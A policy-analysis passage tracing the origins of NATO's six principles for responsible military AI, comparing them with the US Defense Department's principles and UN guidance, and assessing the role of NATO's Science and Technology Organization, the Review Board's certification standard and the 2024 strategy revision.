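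This omission is more informative than the lack of research citations in NATO's public summary of the AI strategy, because the STO's researchers had good reason to mention the strategy if they believed they had shaped it. They may still have been unaware of an indirect effect on the strategy, or unable to discuss it publicly.

The STO's account of a meeting with partner countries in November 2021 also suggests that it did not play a large part in the six principles, which ministers had agreed a month earlier. The STO described setting international norms for new technologies as "a new challenge" for scientific cooperation and said it was well placed to help. It did not cite the principles, which would have been an obvious example if it had done much to shape them.

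NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) counted 301 activities in its shared programme in 2021, 65% more than in 2011, and classed 44% of them as related to at least one emerging and disruptive technology (EDT). These figures show how much research the STO did and on what subjects, but not whether anyone at headquarters read the results.

Policymakers also had advice from outside the STO. The Secretary General's Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies published its first annual report on 25 February 2021, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *The innovation race on disruptive technologies requires close collaboration* (2021). DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association and a member of the group, argued that NATO needed to work closely with companies and the EU, a conclusion in which it had an interest.

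The NATO Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies' *Annual Report 2021* has chapters on DIANA, on NATO as an investor and on recruiting talent, but none specifically on the responsible use of AI. The group therefore seems a stronger rival to the STO as a source of advice on how NATO should organise innovation than on the six principles. The Chief Scientist's office briefed the group in 2021, so the two sources of advice were not fully separate.

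The report of a conference intended to complement the Chief Scientist's work (Wilton Park, 2023) concluded that NATO would have to "understand far better" how new technologies might interact on the battlefield after 2035, and that informed policy depended on this. Here, people close to the STO were arguing for more scientific advice. The report does not test whether NATO had used the advice it already had.

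The STO's own publications do not measure the IST Panel's separate effect on policy. The International Board of Auditors for NATO conducts performance audits as well as financial ones, and an audit that traced STO studies to the officials who received them would be much better evidence of that effect.

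## Where the six principles came from and how they are applied

The closest known source for NATO's six principles is a list of five that the United States adopted in February 2020, twenty months before NATO's ministers agreed on theirs. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, had recommended the list in October 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the recommendations followed 15 months of consultation with experts from industry, government and universities, and with the American public.

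The table sets the commitments in NATO's public summary beside the nearest US equivalents.

| NATO principle | Commitment | Nearest US principle |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI applications comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable" | None; the department treats existing law as the foundation for all five |
| Responsibility and accountability | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" to ensure accountability | Responsible: staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible |
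| Explainability and traceability | Applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with reviewable methods and sources, and NATO or national checks | Traceable: relevant staff have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", with auditable methods, data sources and documentation |
| Reliability | "explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing of "safety, security, and robustness" over the whole life cycle | Reliable: "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" over the whole life cycle |
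| Governability | People can interact appropriately with a system, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and step in if it misbehaves | Governable: nearly the same, as shown below |
| Bias mitigation | "Proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets | Equitable: "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" |

NATO's list and the American one share wording as well as themes. One phrase in the responsibility principles is identical. The reliability principles cover the same points in the same order: a well-defined use, three qualities to test, and testing within that use throughout the system's life. Two teams working independently would be unlikely to spell out reliability in the same order and nearly the same words. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) likewise says NATO's principles "strongly reflect" the American five.

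The US traceability principle requires relevant staff to understand the technology, but NATO changed this to require that the application be understandable. A well-documented system might therefore satisfy NATO's version but not the American one if nobody in the unit had read the documentation. NATO also allowed for both NATO and national certification, so governments could keep their own procedures.

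In the reliability principle, "robustness" replaced "effectiveness". This change fits the Panel's research best, because its task group IST-169 studied robustness. But the draft that the Pentagon received in October 2019 had used "robustness" in the same place. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a survey of Allied policies published two months before the strategy, also lists the word among the civilian AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. NATO's drafters could have taken it from either text.

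### Other governments and the UN

In August 2021, the United States was still the only country to have adopted ethical principles for AI in defence, according to Stanley-Lockman's survey. However, officials from "close partner nations" had taken part in the American consultations, so the US text may already have contained some Allied ideas.

Among European Allies, France had published the most detailed views. Its defence ministry wanted "trustworthy, controlled, and responsible AI", with a level of robustness suited to each application. A British defence laboratory's guide for contractors included the question of whether people would need to explain an AI system's decision, at the time or afterwards. Canada's defence data strategy aimed to eliminate bias. These documents share NATO's themes, but the passages Stanley-Lockman quotes resemble NATO's wording much less than the US text does.

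The EU's civilian guidelines are another likely source for explainability and accountability, which the US headings lack. Four Allies and Finland, which had not yet joined NATO, cited those guidelines in a 2019 paper on AI in defence. According to NATO, its Deputy Secretary General appeared on a panel with the head of the OECD and the EU's ambassador to Washington in 2021, while NATO was finalising its strategy. The panel is evidence of contact, but not that anyone exchanged wording.

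The UN's 11 guiding principles, which governments endorsed in 2019 during talks on lethal autonomous weapons, help explain what NATO added on law. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that risk assessment should be part of design and testing. NATO's strategy covers all three points.

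But the UN list could not have served as a template for all six principles. It concerns weapons, while NATO's principles cover all AI applications, including office software. It does not address bias, and several of its items, such as a warning against treating machines as human, have no equivalent in the strategy.

### Governability in detail

Governability means that people can notice when a system does something they did not intend and can intervene. For example, if a surveillance drone's software began following a civilian ferry instead of a warship, the operator would need some sign of the error and a way to correct it.

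| Element | US text, February 2020 | NATO text, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The department designs AI capabilities "to fulfill their intended functions" | Development and use "according to their intended functions" |
| Human role | Not mentioned | "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| Unintended consequences | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" |
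| Unintended behaviour | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" | Possible steps include "disengagement or deactivation of systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour" |

The entries on unintended consequences are identical, and those on unintended behaviour are nearly so. Stanley-Lockman notes that the Pentagon removed the word "harm" from the governability principle before adopting it. NATO's text also lacks the word, which suggests that its drafters followed the adopted American version here rather than the earlier one.

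NATO's version gives operators more choice, because deactivation is only one of the steps they might take. Switching a system off can be dangerous. A ship under missile attack might be safer if its crew restricted a faulty defence system to fewer targets instead of shutting it down.

The other addition, "human-machine interaction", also appears in the UN principles, which say it should keep the use of weapons within the law. Together, the US and UN texts account for nearly all of NATO's governability principle.

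The Panel's work is a looser match. IST-173 listed human control as a research gap, and IST-157 argued that military AI must remain under appropriate human control. Both address NATO's concern, but neither is known to have proposed NATO's combination of detection, avoidance and deactivation.

An STO paper of October 2019, by Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, came closer. In the part that Stanley-Lockman reproduces, they wanted designers to let a person change a system's behaviour "in time to prevent an undesirable act". NATO's principle does not mention timing, which is the most distinctive part of their requirement.

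### Evidence from the drafting staff

In November 2020 the deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit described the work on AI policy in *NATO Review*, the Alliance's online magazine. Stanley-Lockman identifies the article's author as Edward Hunter Christie, whose 2022 paper also traced the principles to national commitments. The article and the paper therefore count as one well-placed source, and the article is more useful because it predates the strategy.

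Christie wrote that some Allied governments had already made commitments on subjects such as lawfulness, responsibility, reliability and governability. These commitments and the UN principles offered "a baseline for further consultations among Allies". The public summary of the strategy gives much the same origin for the six principles.

Christie used governability to show how a principle could lead to a design requirement. The example included detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and disengaging or deactivating a system that showed unintended behaviour. Christie attributed this to "certain national principles" without naming a country, but the wording is plainly American. So someone on the policy staff was using the US text eleven months before ministers agreed the strategy.

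The same article takes its definition of AI from the 2020 Trends report by the Chief Scientist's office, which is a clear link to the STO. At least one official working on AI policy had therefore used STO advice. The link is hard to trace further because NATO's summary of the strategy contains no definition of AI. Defining AI also does little to establish what responsible use requires.

Another borrowing did reach the strategy. From a 2019 study of the Pentagon by RAND, an American research organisation, Christie took a division of AI into three levels:

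- enterprise AI, such as personnel or financial software, which runs in controlled settings where a failure endangers few people
- mission support AI, such as software for logistics or intelligence, which carries an intermediate risk
- operational AI, such as the control software of an unmanned vehicle, which runs in much less predictable conditions and can fail with very serious results.

Christie suggested that the levels could help NATO set priorities for its principles. Eleven months later, in the summary of its AI strategy, NATO promised responsible use "across the enterprise, mission support and operational levels". The summary lists the three terms in the same order and does not mention RAND.

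NATO used RAND's research without crediting it in the summary, so it could have done the same with a Panel study. RAND's contribution can be traced only because an official had publicly named it beforehand, and no similar mention of the Panel is known.

Christie's choice of sources is still some evidence against the Panel having influenced the principles. The article cites research for its definition of AI, its three levels and even an illustration of image recognition, but on responsible use it cites governments and the UN. If Panel studies had been important to the principles, this would have been a natural place to mention one.

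Some of the drafting staff's sources are unavailable. Stanley-Lockman refers to NATO white papers on AI and autonomy, apparently also by Christie, that are not in circulation. These papers may cite STO research that the magazine article left out.

### The case for the Panel

Stanley-Lockman gives the STO more credit than NATO does. The survey describes the STO's technical reports as helping to "establish a baseline for the Alliance's approach". One example is the Human View, a 2010 framework for describing how people affect a military system's performance and how the system affects them, for instance through workload and training. Another is the paper by Boardman and Butcher. The survey also notes the Trends report's emphasis on explainability, trust and verification methods.

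The IST Panel's record fits this account. Before the strategy, the panel had worked on robustness, explainability, bias and human control, and staff from ACT and the NCI Agency had served on IST-173. The panel's scientists could also have reassured their defence ministries that testing robustness was feasible. NATO's statement that the principles came from "Allied approaches" would cover such advice without mentioning it.

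These themes were common by 2020, so their appearance in both the Panel's reports and the strategy is weak evidence that the Panel influenced the principles. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) noted that many sets of principles already called for human control, and the OECD and EU texts included explainability, robustness and accountability. An official would have come across all of these themes without reading a Panel report.

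Government discussions could also have led IST-173's members to choose some of their subjects. IST-173 published its list of gaps in January 2021, eleven months after the Pentagon adopted its principles. In its highlights for 2021, NATO STO wrote that its work "reflects the NATO high-level policy initiatives". The examples it gave of recent advice to NATO's leaders were a report on integrating women into the armed forces and research on COVID-19.

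These objections do not refute the argument about national advice, but confirming it would require a delegation's briefing papers or the recollections of someone who wrote them.

### The Review Board and its certification standard

The strategy left most of the detail for later. In October 2022, NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, a forum of Allies, to help turn the principles into practice (NATO, 2022). Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society, so a Panel scientist could sit on it.

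The Board's main task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO describes this as a process standard, meaning it covers how people develop and check a system. Such a standard might require a company to test an image recogniser for bias and record the results, without setting a limit on bias. The Board was to draw on NATO's own AI projects, contributions from NATO bodies, and good practice elsewhere. The STO could be one of those bodies, but the Board's founding summary does not name it.

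Enforcement is light, with the people who run NATO's AI projects periodically assessing their own adherence to the principles. NATO bodies must comply with the standard once it exists, but national forces may choose whether to use the Board's tools. Most of the Alliance's forces and weapons belong to its members, so the compulsory rules probably cover only a small share of its military AI. The Board is also instructed not to create unnecessary barriers to adopting the technology.

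Work on the standard began on 7 February 2023, according to NATO. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. It is unclear whether the Board met it. The NATO Library's list of AI news includes the start of the work but not its completion, although the list's newest item from NATO dates from July 2024.

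In that month NATO still described a need to develop recommended practices for certifying AI, so the Board had not settled how to certify it, even if it had issued a standard for internal use.

### Testing and the 2024 revision

David van Weel, who led the Emerging Security Challenges Division, said in December 2021 that "principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well," Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He wanted a network of test centres, co-located with universities, where Allies developing military AI could have it checked against NATO's standards.

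The 2021 summary said only that national test centres "could support" NATO's work on AI through DIANA, the innovation accelerator. The revised strategy of July 2024 was firmer, calling for an Alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation that would use DIANA's test centres. Verification checks whether developers built a system to its specification, and validation checks whether the system meets its users' needs. NATO also acknowledged that it had to learn more about which testers and laboratories were available.

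The revision kept all six principles and urged NATO to adopt generative AI, which produces text, code, images and audio, as soon as possible. This makes the reliability principle harder to apply, because a general-purpose model has many uses to test, while a system that identifies ships has one main use. A model that drafts orders well may still summarise intelligence badly, so testers would have to assess each application separately, including the instructions and data that its developers had added to the model.

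Like its predecessor, the public summary of the 2024 strategy does not mention the STO. The omission is more significant this time because the summary names several other NATO bodies and programmes, including DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund. A passage on joint AI research mentions the Science for Peace and Security Programme, which supports research with partner countries, but not the STO.

The STO may still have contributed. Its 2023 highlights list a horizon scan on AI under the heading "Responsive". The revised strategy refers to monitoring trends in AI, and such a scan would be useful for that.

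Since then, progress has been clearer on data and on test facilities in general than on certifying AI. NATO approved a public version of its Data Quality Framework in August 2025. This matters for bias mitigation because the revised strategy treats good data without unintended bias as a precondition for reliable AI. In October 2026, DIANA and Ukraine agreed to cooperate on developing and testing new technologies (NATO, 2026), though the agreement is not specific to AI.

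Neither the Board's founding summary nor that of the revised strategy cites the Panel's research on testing. There is an obvious use for it. A test centre could apply the definition of robustness given earlier by measuring

A(ε) = test cases the model gets right under every change no larger than ε / all test cases.

If a model correctly identifies 940 of 1,000 unaltered images, but only 820 when an adversary may make any change of size up to ε to each image, its ordinary accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 82%. A certification standard could require developers to report both figures and justify their choice of ε.

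The second figure is hard to calculate for large models because testers cannot try every possible change. In August 2022, when the Review Board was about to start work, Granak and colleagues still listed the robustness of machine learning, and testing methods that resist manipulated inputs, among the challenges for future research. The Panel could offer the Board some useful methods, but the STO did not yet consider the problem solved.
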